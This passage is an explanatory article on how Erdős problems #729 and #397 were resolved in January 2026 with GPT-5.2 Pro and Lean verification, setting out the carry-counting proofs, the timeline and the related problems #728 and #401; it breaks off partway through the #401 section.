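# Erdős problems #729 and #397: what GPT-5.2 Pro proved in January 2026 and how the proofs were checked

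## What the two problems ask, and when they were solved

Erdős problems #729 and #397 are two questions in number theory by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Problem #729 concerns factorials, and #397 concerns products of binomial coefficients. In January 2026, people working with GPT-5.2 Pro, an AI model from OpenAI, answered yes to #729 and no to #397. These answers came within days of a better-known result with the same model, the solution of Erdős problem #728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes #728 as the first Erdős problem that an AI system fully solved on its own. The proof for #729 modifies the proof for #728, while the answer to #397 is separate and takes a few lines of school algebra.

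Erdős, who died in 1996, wrote more than a thousand papers and spent years at a time travelling, staying with friends and handing out problems wherever he went. He often offered a cash prize for a solution, from $10 to several thousand. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which problems had been solved. In early 2023 he put a couple of hundred of them on a website, mostly for his own use. Around the time of the January solutions, the site listed 1,179 problems, 483 of them solved, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). By August 2026 it listed 565 as solved and 652 as open. Labels like #729 are the site's catalogue numbers and don't indicate difficulty. Since August 2025 each problem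 has also had a comment thread, where professionals and hobbyists post attempts and point out errors in them.

GPT-5.2 Pro was OpenAI's most capable model at the time, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. It writes mathematical arguments in ordinary prose, and these can contain mistakes. Writing a proof in Lean, a programming language, lets a computer check every step. Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, writes Lean proofs, often starting from informal arguments like those GPT-5.2 Pro produces.

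### Problem #729

Take positive whole numbers a, b and n, and consider whether a!·b! divides n!. If a+b is at most n, it always does. Once a+b is larger than n, it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't. For instance, 10! happens to equal 7!·6!, so a = 7, b = 6, n = 10 works even though a+b is 13. Call the excess a+b−n the gap, or k; here the gap is 3. Raise a to 8, so that the gap is 4, and the division fails:

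10!/(8!·6!) = 1/8.

It fails in a mild way, though, because 2 is the only prime in the denominator.

Problem #729 is about failures of this mild kind. For a fixed constant C > 0, are there infinitely many triples a, b, n for which the gap exceeds C log n and the denominator of n!/(a!·b!), in lowest terms, has no prime factor above some bound that depends only on C? The bound can be very large, but it can't grow with n. Here and below, log is the natural logarithm.

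Counting powers of primes explains why the gap is measured against log n. The p-adic valuation of a number x, written v_p(x), is the exponent of the prime p in the factorisation of x. It is negative when p divides the denominator of x in lowest terms. For example, v_2(12) = 2 and v_2(1/8) = −3. The prime p is absent from the denominator of n!/(a!·b!) in lowest terms exactly when v_p(n!/(a!·b!)) ≥ 0.

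For factorials there is an exact rule, Legendre's formula:

v_p(n!) = ⌊n/p⌋ + ⌊n/p²⌋ + ⌊n/p³⌋ + … = (n − s_p(n))/(p − 1).

The brackets mean rounding down, and s_p(n) is the sum of the digits of n in base p. The first form counts the factors of p in n!. Every multiple of p up to n contributes one, every multiple of p² contributes a second, and so on. For 10! and p = 2, this gives 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. The second form gives the same value and is usually easier to use. In binary, 10 is 1010, its digits add up to 2, and 10 − 2 = 8.

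With this formula one can redo an easy argument of Erdős from 1968, which *Problem #729*, a copy of Bloom's page for the problem, also sketches. Suppose a!·b! does divide n!. Then the exponent of 2 in a!·b! is no larger than the exponent of 2 in n!, so

(a − s_2(a)) + (b − s_2(b)) ≤ n − s_2(n),

which rearranges to

k ≤ s_2(a) + s_2(b) − s_2(n).

A number no larger than n has at most about log n/log 2 binary digits, each 0 or 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most about 2.9 log n, so the gap is at most a constant times log n. In the example above, the two sides are equal. In binary, 7 is 111, 6 is 110 and 10 is 1010, so the right-hand side is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, the same as the gap. Replacing 7 with 8, which is 1000 in binary, lowers the right-hand side to 1 and raises the gap to 4. The gap then exceeds the right-hand side by 3, which is why the denominator has a factor of 2³.

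Since this argument uses only the prime 2, an obvious next step is to ignore 2, and perhaps a few more small primes, and see whether the gap can then grow faster. It can't, if the list of ignored primes stays fixed. The same calculation goes through at any prime q that one has not ignored, and it caps the gap at roughly

(2(q − 1)/log q) · log n.

But the cap grows with q, and at q = 101 it is about 43 log n. So if C is 50, the prime 101 must appear in the denominator once n is large, and any bound that works for C = 50 must allow 101. This is why the bound in #729 depends on C.

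That much is routine, but the problem is hard because a suitable triple must satisfy the condition at every prime above the bound at once, including primes about as large as log n or n. Applying the inequality above to one prime at a time gives no reason to think that such triples exist.

For every C, there is a bound for which infinitely many triples a, b, n meet the conditions. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and the forum user Leeham proved this with ChatGPT and Aristotle.

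The "yes" can be misread because Bloom's page also paraphrases the problem as whether the logarithmic limit on the gap still holds if one ignores what happens at small primes. The calculation with q shows that it does hold for any one fixed cut-off. The new proof rules out the stronger claim that a single constant works for all cut-offs.

Problem #728 concerns the same gap, k, but relaxes the condition differently, so that a!·b! must divide n!·k!. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, this holds for infinitely many a, b, n with a and b both between εn and (1−ε)n and k between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. No prime is exempt, but the factor k! makes divisibility easier. In the failed example above, where the gap is 4, multiplying by 4! turns 1/8 into 24/8 = 3, a whole number.

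The ε condition in #728 rules out the trivial solution a = n, b = k, where a!·b! equals n!·k! for any k. #729 needs no such condition, because the same choice gives n!/(n!·k!) = 1/k!, whose denominator is divisible by every prime up to k, and k grows with n.

### Problem #397

The second problem is about central binomial coefficients, the numbers

C(2m,m) = (2m)!/(m!·m!),

which count the ways to choose m things from 2m. (This C, with two numbers in brackets after it, has nothing to do with the constant C in #729.) The first six are 2, 6, 20, 70, 252 and 924. Erdős's question was whether there are only finitely many equalities between a product of such numbers and another product of such numbers, with all the indices different. If an index could appear on both sides, one could write the same coefficient left and right and produce as many equalities as one liked.

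Two positive whole numbers are equal exactly when every prime has the same exponent in both, so it helps to know the exponent of a prime p in C(2m,m). By Kummer's theorem, that exponent is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. A carry is the 1 that passes to the next place when the sum in one place is at least p.

For example, C(10,5) = 252 = 2²·3²·7. In binary, 5 is written 101. Adding it to itself produces a carry in the last place and another in the first, since each gives 1 + 1. The middle place gives 0 + 0 plus the incoming 1, which doesn't carry. There are two carries, so the exponent of 2 is 2. In base 3, 5 is written 12 and both places carry, so the exponent of 3 is also 2. In base 5 it is written 10, and doubling that gives 20 with no carry, so 5 does not divide 252. In base 7 it is written 5, and 5 + 5 makes one carry, so the exponent of 7 is 1. For any prime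 above 10, the sum 5 + 5 fits in one digit, so nothing carries.

Kummer's theorem follows from Legendre's formula in a couple of lines. Legendre's formula for (2m)! and for the two copies of m! gives

v_p(C(2m,m)) = (2·s_p(m) − s_p(2m))/(p − 1).

Doubling each base-p digit of m without carrying gives a digit sum of 2·s_p(m). Each carry then subtracts p from one place and adds 1 to the next, which lowers the digit sum by p − 1. After all the carries, the digit sum is s_p(2m), so the fraction (2·s_p(m) − s_p(2m))/(p − 1) is the number of carries.

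In these terms, an equality of the kind Erdős asked about means that, for every prime p, doubling the indices on the left in base p produces the same total number of carries as doubling the indices on the right. This is a strong condition on a few numbers, and one can see why somebody might guess that it holds only finitely often.

Erdős had worked on related questions since the 1960s. In *On Some Divisibility Properties of (2n choose n)* (1964), he used a rougher result related to Kummer's theorem, that p fails to divide C(2n,n) exactly when all the base-p digits of n are below p/2. He also proved that a central binomial coefficient is never a product of smaller ones, even if repeats are allowed. There is a prime p between n and 2n, and it divides C(2n,n). If C(2n,n) were a product of smaller central binomial coefficients, p would divide one of them, say C(2a,a), so 2a ≥ p > n. But Erdős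 had just shown that C(2a,a) never divides C(2n,n) when a < n < 2a, so no such product exists.

If each side can have several coefficients, with repeats allowed, there are instead infinitely many equalities. Erdős called this easy to see and gave no details, but a counting argument proves it. The first N central binomial coefficients have only prime factors below 2N, and for large N there are fewer than N such primes. Since there are then more coefficients than primes, some of the coefficients must satisfy a multiplicative relation. However, such a relation can require high powers of the coefficients. Erdős wrote that he did not know whether there was any solution in which every coefficient appears only to the first power.

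There are infinitely many solutions, so the answer to #397 is no. Neel Somani obtained this answer from GPT-5.2 Pro. Çelebi (2026) describes him as a software engineer and former quantitative researcher in *OpenAI GPT 5.2 cracks Erdős math problem in 15 minutes*. The answer is a single identity, with three coefficients on each side, that gives a new equality for every whole number from 2 upwards. *Problem #397*, a copy of Bloom's page, records it under Somani's name. Its proof doesn't involve carries or any particular prime. The identity achieves what the counting argument does, but with every exponent equal to 1, which the counting argument can't guarantee.

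### The dates

Most of the dates come from Sothanaphan, a regular commenter on the site who wrote up the #728 proof and its history. Barreto announced a Lean proof for #728 on 4 January, but the site's wording of the problem was ambiguous, and forum participants counted this first version as a partial result. Barreto went back to GPT-5.2 Pro the next day, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a Lean proof of the version they had settled on. (Quanta Magazine credits #728 jointly to Barreto and a friend, Liam Price.) The solution of #729 followed on 10 January, and that of #401, a later and slightly more precise relative of #729, on 11 January.

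For #397 the date takes a little piecing together. Harvey (2026), in *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem*, wrote on Monday 12 January that the problem had fallen "this weekend". A blog post from the Sunday, *Understanding Erdős Problem #397 with chatgpt* (2026), already contains the full identity. So the answer was public by 11 January, and the solution itself dates from that day or the day before. (The thirty years in Harvey's headline are the time since Erdős's death. His 1964 remark makes the question, in some form, about twice as old.)

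| January 2026 | Problem | Result | Who ran the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | #728 | First version, later counted as partial | Kevin Barreto |
| 6 | #728 | Lean proof of the intended version | Kevin Barreto |
| 10 | #729 | Answer: yes | Kevin Barreto and Leeham |
| 10 or 11 | #397 | Answer: no | Neel Somani |
| 11 | #401 | Solved by a variant of the same argument | Kevin Barreto, in part |

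Only #728 was solved in the first week of January, and the rest of the series followed a few days later. Copies of the pages on Bloom's site show the answer to #397 by 14 January and the answer to #729 by 16 January.

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues, a team led from Google DeepMind, ran their research agent, Aletheia, on the 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's site. Aletheia found the same counterexample to #397, but the team was still checking its results against the literature when Somani's solution appeared, so it had published nothing. The team says it can confirm the date from internal logs and is content to cede priority.

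## The carry argument that #728 and #729 share

Both proofs look for triples of one special shape. Take a large number m and a much smaller number k, and set

n = 2m, b = m, a = m + k.

Then a+b−n = k, so one can give the gap any size one likes, and only the divisibility is left to deal with. Since (m+k)! is m! times (m+1)(m+2)…(m+k), the fraction in #729 becomes

n!/(a!·b!) = C(2m,m) / ((m+1)(m+2)…(m+k)).

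In #728 there is an extra k! on top. Dividing the product (m+1)…(m+k) by k! gives the binomial coefficient C(m+k,k), so

n!·k!/(a!·b!) = C(2m,m) / C(m+k,k),

and a triple of this shape works for #728 exactly when C(m+k,k) divides C(2m,m).

Sothanaphan, whose paper translates Aristotle's Lean proof of #728 into ordinary mathematics, compares the exponents of each prime p in C(2m,m) and C(m+k,k). By Kummer's theorem, the exponent of p in C(2m,m) is the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. The same m must therefore produce, for every prime p, at least as many carries as the exponent of p in C(m+k,k).

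A small case shows what can go wrong. Take m = 118 and k = 5. Then

C(123,5) = (119·120·121·122·123)/120 = 119·121·122·123,

which has seven different prime factors.

| Prime p | Digits of 118 in base p | Carries when doubling 118 | Exponent of p in C(123,5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 2, 2, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 10, 8 | 2 | 2 |
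| 17 | 6, 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 41 | 2, 36 | 1 | 1 |
| 61 | 1, 57 | 1 | 1 |

Divisibility fails only at the prime 3. In base 3 the number 118 has no digit 2, so doubling it produces no carry, and C(236,118)/C(123,5) is a fraction with denominator 3. Increasing m by one fixes this. The base-3 digits of 119 are 1, 1, 1, 0, 2, so doubling it produces a carry from the final 2, and C(124,5) divides C(238,119). Problem #728 requires arbitrarily large m of this kind, with k growing in proportion to log m.

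### The exponent of p in a run of consecutive numbers

The first step is an upper bound on the exponent of p in (m+1)(m+2)…(m+k). Let V_p be the largest exponent of p in any single one of these k factors. The claim is that

v_p((m+1)…(m+k)) ≤ v_p(k!) + V_p.

To prove it, count the multiples of p, p², p³ and so on among the k factors, as in Legendre's formula. A run of k consecutive whole numbers contains either ⌊k/p^j⌋ or ⌊k/p^j⌋ + 1 multiples of p^j, depending on where the run starts. Once j is larger than V_p, it contains none. So the total is at most

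(⌊k/p⌋ + 1) + (⌊k/p²⌋ + 1) + … ,

with V_p brackets in the sum. The rounded-down terms add up to at most v_p(k!), by Legendre's formula, and the ones add up to V_p.

The same count also gives a lower bound. Any run of k consecutive numbers contains at least ⌊k/p^j⌋ multiples of p^j, so the exponent of p in the product is at least v_p(k!). It exceeds v_p(k!) by at most V_p, the exponent of p in one factor. For m = 118, k = 5 and p = 3, the product contains two factors of 3, one from 120 and one from 123. Since 5! contains one factor of 3 and V_3 is 1, the product reaches the upper bound of 1 + 1 = 2.

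Dividing by k! now gives

v_p(C(m+k,k)) ≤ V_p.

For small primes p, V_p is much smaller than the exponent of p in (m+1)…(m+k). The exponent of 2 in this product is about k or more, whereas V_2 is usually close to log k/log 2. For #728 it is therefore enough to find an m such that, for every prime p, doubling m in base p produces at least V_p carries.

### Primes above 2k

For a prime p larger than 2k, this holds for every m. At most one of the numbers m+1, …, m+k is a multiple of p, since any two of them differ by less than p. If none is, V_p is 0 and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let m+i be the multiple, and let p^J be the highest power of p that divides it, so V_p = J.

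In base p, the number m+i ends in exactly J zeros. Subtracting i to get m turns the last zero into p−i and the other J−1 zeros into p−1, just as 5000 − 3 = 4997 in decimal. Since i ≤ k < p/2, all J of these digits are larger than p/2. Doubling a digit larger than p/2 always produces a carry, whether or not one comes in from the right, so doubling m produces a carry at each of its last J digits.

The row for 11 in the table is an example. Here m+3 = 121 = 11², so m = 118, which has the digits 10 and 8 in base 11. Doubling the 8 gives 16, which carries. Doubling the 10 and adding the carried 1 gives 21, which also carries. These two carries match the two factors of 11 in 121.

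The case i = 1 works for every prime p because all J digits are then p−1. This proves the old fact that m+1 always divides C(2m,m). Carl Pomerance extended the digit argument from m+1 to m+k in his 2015 paper *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient*.

### Primes up to 2k

When p is at most 2k, the digit p−i can be small, and the argument fails. The table has an example at p = 3. There are fewer than 2k such primes, and since k is about a constant times log m, they are tiny compared with m. So m has many digits in each of these bases. If its digits look random, about half of them carry, which is far more than V_p carries.

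To make this precise, fix a large number M, let m run over the whole numbers from M to 2M, and set k = ⌊c log M⌋ for a constant c. For each prime p up to 2k, look only at the last

L_p = ⌊0.9 log M/log p⌋

digits of m in base p. These digits depend only on the remainder of m on division by p^(L_p), which is at most M^0.9. The range from M to 2M is much longer than that, so every remainder turns up almost equally often. Choosing m at random from the range therefore makes the last L_p digits behave almost exactly like independent random digits from 0 to p−1. The factor 0.9 is there for this reason. If one used all the digits, the modulus would be about as large as M and the count would no longer come out even.

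Call a digit large if it is at least p/2. Every large digit forces a carry. For p = 2 the only large digit is 1, so the probability that a random digit is large is 1/2. For odd p, there are (p−1)/2 large digits out of p, and the probability is

(p−1)/(2p).

The probability that a digit is large is 1/3 for p = 3, 2/5 for p = 5 and 3/7 for p = 7. It approaches 1/2 as p grows and is never below 1/3. Multiplying this probability by L_p gives the expected number of large digits, μ.

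The number of large digits can fall short of μ, but it rarely falls far short. The Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for repeated independent trials, says that the probability of getting at most μ/2 large digits is no more than

e^(−μ/8).

Suppose M has 335 decimal digits. In base 2, L_p is about 1,000 and μ is about 500, so the bound is e^(−62.5), less than one in 10²⁷. In base 997, L_p is about 100 and μ is about 50, so the bound is roughly 1 in 500. The bound is weakest for the largest of the small primes because m has the fewest digits in those bases.

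Having at least μ/2 carries helps only if V_p is smaller than μ/2, and it is usually much smaller. Let J_p be log k/log p rounded down, so that p^(J_p) is the largest power of p not exceeding k. Any k consecutive numbers include a multiple of p^(J_p), but they include a multiple of a much higher power only by coincidence. Such a coincidence can break the divisibility. For example, with m = 5 and k = 3, the last factor is 8 = 2³, but doubling 5 in binary produces only two carries, so C(8,3) = 56 does not divide C(10,5) = 252.

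Sothanaphan calls these coincidences spikes, and counts an m as bad for p if V_p reaches J_p + t, where t is 10 log log M rounded up. This happens only if p^(J_p+t) divides one of the numbers m+1, …, m+k. For a given i, the condition that it divides m+i fixes the remainder of m on division by p^(J_p+t), so it holds for about one m in every p^(J_p+t). There are k choices of i, and k is less than p^(J_p+1). Hence the share of m with a spike at p is at most about

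k/p^(J_p+t) < p^(1−t).

An m that avoids both kinds of trouble at p has at least μ/2 carries in base p, and its V_p is below J_p + t. The quantity μ is at least a constant times log M/log log M, uniformly over the primes up to 2k. Both J_p and t are at most a constant times log log M, which grows far more slowly. So once M is large enough, μ/2 exceeds J_p + t, and m has more carries than required.

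A single m must do this for all the small primes together. Here the proof simply adds up the failures. There are fewer than 2k primes to consider, so the share of m with too few large digits in at least one base is at most about

2k · e^(−μ/8),

where μ now stands for its smallest value over those primes. The factor 2k grows like log M, while the exponential shrinks faster than any power of log M, so the product tends to 0. For spikes the corresponding total is about 2k · 2^(1−t). The choice of t makes 2^(−t) smaller than 1/(log M)⁶, so this tends to 0 as well. The remainders are not perfectly evenly distributed, but the correction this requires is at most about k · M^0.9 plus k², negligible next to the M+1 numbers in the range.

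When the two totals add up to less than 1, some m between M and 2M avoids every kind of failure. The proof only needs each failure to be rare enough by itself. Adding the probabilities doesn't require independence between different bases, which helps because it is hard to determine how a number's binary digits relate to its base-3 digits.

Combined with the argument for primes above 2k, this choice of m ensures that C(m+k,k) divides C(2m,m). If c lies strictly between the constants C₁ and C₂ of #728, the gap k lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n for large M, because log n and log M differ by a bounded amount. Both a and b are close to n/2, so the ε condition also holds. Repeating this with larger and larger M gives infinitely many triples.

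The estimates are crude. For c = 1 and with the constants as written, μ/2 exceeds J_p + t for every small prime only once M has more than a thousand digits, although m = 119 and k = 5 already satisfy the divisibility. This doesn't matter for a statement about infinitely many triples, and looser estimates make the proof shorter.

### The general theorem on surplus carries

The counting proves more than #728 requires. The share of bad m up to x tends to 0 as x grows, so the divisibility holds for almost all m. The number of carries also exceeds V_p by a margin of the same order as the number of digits of m in base p.

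After #728, #729 and #401 had all been solved, Sothanaphan wrote an appendix that combines these observations into a general theorem, in order to derive all three solutions from one statement. The theorem is therefore tidier than the mathematics the AI systems produced, and it doesn't show how they found the answers.

The theorem says that there are positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for almost all m, the following holds for every k from 0 up to exp(c₁√(log m)) and every prime p:

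- if p ≤ 2k, then v_p(C(2m,m)) − v_p(C(m+k,k)) ≥ c₂ log m/log p;
- if p > 2k, then v_p(C(2m,m)) − v_p(C(m+k,k)) ≥ 0.

The second line repeats the argument for large primes. The first is new in that it gives the size of the surplus. For example, when m = 119 and k = 5, the exponent of 2 is 6 in C(238,119) and 3 in C(124,5), so the surplus is 3. A surplus of zero is enough for #728. In #729, the numerator lacks the factor k!, so the surplus has to make up for it.

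The range of k is also much longer than before. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that the main limit on k in the proof of #728 is that 2k · e^(−μ/8) must tend to 0. As k grows, there are more small primes, and m has fewer digits in the largest of those bases. If k is exp(c₁√(log m)), m still has at least about √(log m)/c₁ digits in each base. The failure probability in each base is then at most the exponential of minus a constant times √(log m)/c₁. For small enough c₁, this bound multiplied by the number of primes still tends to 0. The allowance t for spikes must rise to the order of √(log M), but the surplus is large enough to cover the increase.

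Counting carries more carefully allows a larger c₁. The proof of #728 counts only the digits that carry without an incoming carry, which for p = 3 is a third of them on average. But in base 3 the digit 1 also carries if a 1 comes in from the right, since 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. In general, for odd p, a random digit carries with probability 1/2 − 1/(2p) without an incoming carry and 1/2 + 1/(2p) with one. Over many digits these balance out, and half of the positions carry in every base. With this refinement, which came out of a conversation with ChatGPT, Sothanaphan showed that any c₁ below √(log 2), about 0.83, is allowed. Pomerance, in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, reached the same range for the divisibility by a closely related method. For a number m with a hundred digits, log m is about 230, while exp(0.8√(log m)) is around 187,000.

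Beyond √(log 2) the divisibility probably stops holding for almost all m. Suppose k = exp(c√(log m)) with c above that value, and consider the primes slightly larger than k. In such a base m has about √(log m)/c digits, so the probability that none of them carries is about

2^(−√(log m)/c) = exp(−(log 2/c)·√(log m)).

There are exp(c√(log m)) such primes, up to a factor that matters little here. If c > log 2/c, or equivalently c > √(log 2), we expect many of these primes not to divide C(2m,m), and a fixed proportion of those to divide C(m+k,k). This argument treats the digits of m in different bases as independent, an assumption the proof does not need. Sothanaphan offers it only as a heuristic.

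## How the shared argument settles #729, and how that differs from #728

*On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)* (Erdős, Graham and colleagues, 1975) returns to Erdős's logarithmic bound on the gap k = a+b−n in its closing remarks: "It is possible that this is due only to the small primes." Problem #729 is the paper's precise version of that guess. Problem #728 comes straight after it.

The answer to #729 confirms the guess. No single constant works in Erdős's bound if one may ignore as many small primes as one likes.

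### The two conditions as carry counts

Kummer's theorem also applies to the sum of two different numbers. The exponent of p in the binomial coefficient C(N,a) is the number of carries when one adds a and N−a in base p. Since k = a+b−n, the sums a+b and n+k are equal, and we call their common value N.

*Problem #728*, a copy of Bloom's page for that problem, rewrites its condition as C(N,k) dividing C(N,a). Let carries(x, y) stand for the number of carries when one adds x and y in base p. Then a!·b! divides n!·k! exactly when, for every prime p,

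carries(a, b) ≥ carries(n, k).

In #729 there is no k! to help, so the exponent of p in k! moves to the other side. The prime p is absent from the denominator of n!/(a!·b!) exactly when

carries(a, b) ≥ carries(n, k) + v_p(k!).

Problem #728 requires the first inequality at every prime, while #729 requires the second, which is harder to satisfy, but only at primes above the bound.

With n = 10 and b = 5, one can see the two conditions come apart.

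| a | Gap k | n!/(a!·b!) | The same, times k! |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 3 | 3/4 | 9/2 |
| 9 | 4 | 1/12 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 1/120 | 1 |

Exact divisibility stops after a = 7. With a = 9 the ratio is 1/12, so 2 and 3 are the only primes in the denominator, and multiplying by 4! = 24 gives a whole number. With a = 8 the ratio is 3/4, and multiplying by 3! = 6 gives 9/2. The 2 remains in the denominator because, in binary, 8 + 5 (1000 + 101) has no carries, while 10 + 3 (1010 + 11) has one. With a = 9, 9 + 5 has one carry and 10 + 4 has none.

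So the row for a = 8 fails the condition of #728, although its denominator contains no prime except 2. The last row, with a = n and b = k, is the trivial solution of #728 that leaves all of k! in the denominator. Since a + b is then the same sum as n + k, the carries agree at every prime and the first inequality holds with equality.

*Problem #728* lists other trivial solutions, among them b = n−1 with a any large divisor of n. For n = 100 and a = 50, the number 100!·49!/(50!·99!) is 2. Without the 49!, it is 2/49!, which has primes up to 47 in the denominator, so a solution like this has no bearing on #729.

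Still, any solution of #728 meets part of the requirement for #729. If n!·k!/(a!·b!) is a whole number, the denominator of n!/(a!·b!) divides k!, so it has no prime factor above k. When k is about C log n, the primes still to be ruled out are those between the fixed bound and k.

### A limit on the gap in #729 but not in #728

The carry form also gives a quick proof of Erdős's bound, with a better constant than the digit sums gave. Suppose a prime q is absent from the denominator. Then

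carries(a, b) ≥ v_q(k!).

The number of carries can't exceed the number of places, so the left side is at most about log n/log q. By Legendre's formula, the right side is (k − s_q(k))/(q−1), which is close to k/(q−1) because the digit sum of k is tiny compared with k. Hence k is at most about

((q−1)/log q) · log n.

For q = 2 the constant is 1/log 2, about 1.44. The digit-sum argument gave a constant twice as large for every q, or about 2.9 for q = 2, because it allowed a and b to have the largest possible digit sums while n had the smallest. These three extremes can't occur together when a+b is so close to n.

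#728 has no v_q(k!) term, and therefore no built-in upper limit on the gap. The general theorem allows gaps up to exp(c₁√(log n)), much more than any constant multiple of log n, and the trivial solutions allow still larger ones. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a page in its Lean collection of open problems, therefore includes both a lower and an upper limit on the gap in its formal statement. It notes that the problem is trivial without the assumption that a+b is within a constant times log n of n. #729 needs only a lower limit, because any single prime above the bound supplies the upper one.

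### From surplus carries to #729

The triples from before have n = 2m, b = m and a = m+k. For these, carries(a, b) − carries(n, k) is the surplus in the general theorem, which is the exponent of p in C(2m,m) minus its exponent in C(m+k,k). For almost all m, this surplus is at least 0 at every prime, which settles #728.

For #729, as Sothanaphan derives it, the surplus must also cover v_p(k!). Above k this costs nothing, because k! has no prime factor larger than k. For primes up to k, the theorem gives a surplus of at least c₂ log m/log p, while

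v_p(k!) ≤ k/(p−1).

Choose k just above C log n, so that k/(p−1) is about C log m/(p−1). Then p is absent from the denominator whenever

c₂/log p > C/(p−1), or equivalently (p−1)/log p > C/c₂.

The factor log m appears on both sides and cancels, so the bound on the primes doesn't grow with n. Since (p−1)/log p increases without bound as p grows, the inequality holds for all primes above a threshold that depends only on C.

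For example, if C = 5 and m is near 10^1000, then log n is about 2,303 and k = 11,517 is just large enough. In each base, about half the digits of a typical m produce a carry.

| Prime p | Digits of m in base p, about | Carries to expect | Exponent of p in k! |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3,322 | 1,661 | 11,507 |
| 3 | 2,096 | 1,048 | 5,754 |
| 37 | 638 | 319 | 319 |
| 41 | 620 | 310 | 286 |
| 101 | 499 | 249 | 115 |
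| 1,009 | 333 | 166 | 11 |

For p = 2 and p = 3, the number of carries is far smaller than the exponent of p in k!, so large powers of both primes remain in the denominator. For primes p ≥ 41, the number of carries is larger than that exponent. (The exponent of p in C(m+k,k) must also be subtracted from the number of carries, but it is usually only a few units.) As p grows, the number of carries falls like 1/log p, whereas the exponent of p in k! falls roughly like 1/p.

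#### What had to change in the #728 proof

Bloom's page, as copied in *Problem #729*, describes Barreto and Leeham's proof only as a modification of the argument for #728, so their proof does not necessarily use the general theorem, which came later. A small modification is enough because the #728 argument already finds an m with far more carries in every small base than #728 requires, and the extra carries can go towards v_p(k!).

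The crude constants in that proof are good enough. The proof uses nine tenths of the digits, of which at least a third are large on average, and keeps half of that number. The surplus is therefore about 0.15 log m/log p or more, and the condition becomes (p−1)/log p > C/0.15. For C = 1 the denominator has no prime factor above 19, and for C = 5 it has none above 167. These bounds are far from the best possible, but #729 requires only that some bound exist.

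### How the bound on the primes depends on C

Sothanaphan's last appendix replaces c₂ by an explicit constant. Counting every carry, including those that depend on a carry from the right, gives a surplus as close as one likes to

log m/(2 log p)

for almost all m. So p is absent from the denominator, for almost all m, whenever (p−1)/log p > 2C.

The limit in the other direction holds for all triples a, b, n, not just those with b = m and n = 2m. If C is larger than (q−1)/log q, the prime q must appear in the denominator once n is large enough. The following table applies these two inequalities to particular values of C. Sothanaphan proves the bound on the surplus but doesn't include such a table.

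| C | Primes that must appear once n is large | Primes that one has to allow, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | none | none |
| 1 | none | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 to 7 |
| 5 | 2 to 13 | 2 to 37 |
| 10 | 2 to 37 | 2 to 89 |
| 50 | 2 to 283 | 2 to 647 |

For C = 1, allowing the primes 2 and 3 is enough, since (5−1)/log 5 is about 2.49, which is above 2. For C = 5, (p−1)/log p has to exceed 10. It is 9.97 at p = 37 and 10.77 at p = 41, so no prime above 37 is needed. The primes 2, 3 and 5 must occur for C = 5, because the digit-sum cap of 2(q−1)/log q is below 5 for each of them, reaching 4.97 at q = 5. The carry argument is stronger and shows that 7, 11 and 13 must occur too.

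That leaves the primes from 17 to 37 undecided for C = 5. The two inequalities differ by a factor of 2 because the first assumes a carry in every place, which is the maximum, and the second assumes carries in half the places, as happens for a typical m. A much rarer m might have enough extra carries in base 17, for example, to keep 17 out of the denominator, but it would be hard to find one that doesn't have too few carries in some other base.

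For almost all m, though, the last column is exact. Sothanaphan shows this at the prime 2. The exponent of 2 in C(2m,m) is the number of 1s in the binary form of m, which for almost all m is close to half the number of digits, or log m/(2 log 2). The exponent of 2 in k! is nearly k. Since (m+1)…(m+k) is a multiple of k!, it can't divide C(2m,m) once k is larger than log m/(2 log 2) by any fixed proportion. The same reasoning works for any other fixed prime p, with k/(p−1) in place of k. So for C = 5 and triples of this shape, the primes in the denominator are, for almost all m, exactly the twelve from 2 to 37. In the example with m near 10^1000, the two counts at 37 were equal because 5 is so close to the threshold there (4.985). For much larger m, the exponent in k! is larger by about 0.3 percent.

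### Exact divisibility below 0.72

At C = 0.7 no primes are necessary at all. The threshold is

1/(2 log 2) ≈ 0.721.

For C below this constant, the inequality (p−1)/log p > 2C holds at p = 2 and therefore at every prime. The denominator is then 1, so a!·b! divides n! exactly, with a gap above C log n. Pomerance found the same constant by hand. Erdős and colleagues had already stated in 1975 that, for some positive c, exact divisibility holds for almost all n = 2m with a gap of c log m. They omitted the proof, calling it fairly simple.

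So for C below 0.72 the answer to #729 is yes without ignoring any prime, and the question is interesting only for larger C. Between 0.72 and 1.44, the arguments here don't settle whether exact divisibility happens for infinitely many n. It fails for almost all m in triples with n = 2m and b = m, but there could still be infinitely many exceptions. Above 1.44, the prime 2 must appear for every large n. Finding the best constant for exact divisibility seems to be a separate problem. *Problem #400*, a copy of Bloom's page for a question about the largest possible gap for a given n, still listed that constant as unknown in January 2026.

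### Problem #401 from the same examples

Erdős and Ronald Graham returned to the subject in 1980 with a version that names the ignored primes. Let p_r be the r-th prime. Problem #401 asks for a function f(r) that tends to infinity with r, such that for each r there are infinitely many n with numbers a and b satisfying

a+b > n + f(r) log n and a!·b! divides n!·2^n·3^n·…·p_r^n.

Unlike in #729, the exempt primes are the first r primes, and the exemption is limited because the extra factor contains each of them only n times.

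That limit makes almost no difference. For the triples above, the exponent of p in the denominator is

v_p(m!) + v_p((m+k)!) − v_p((2m)!),

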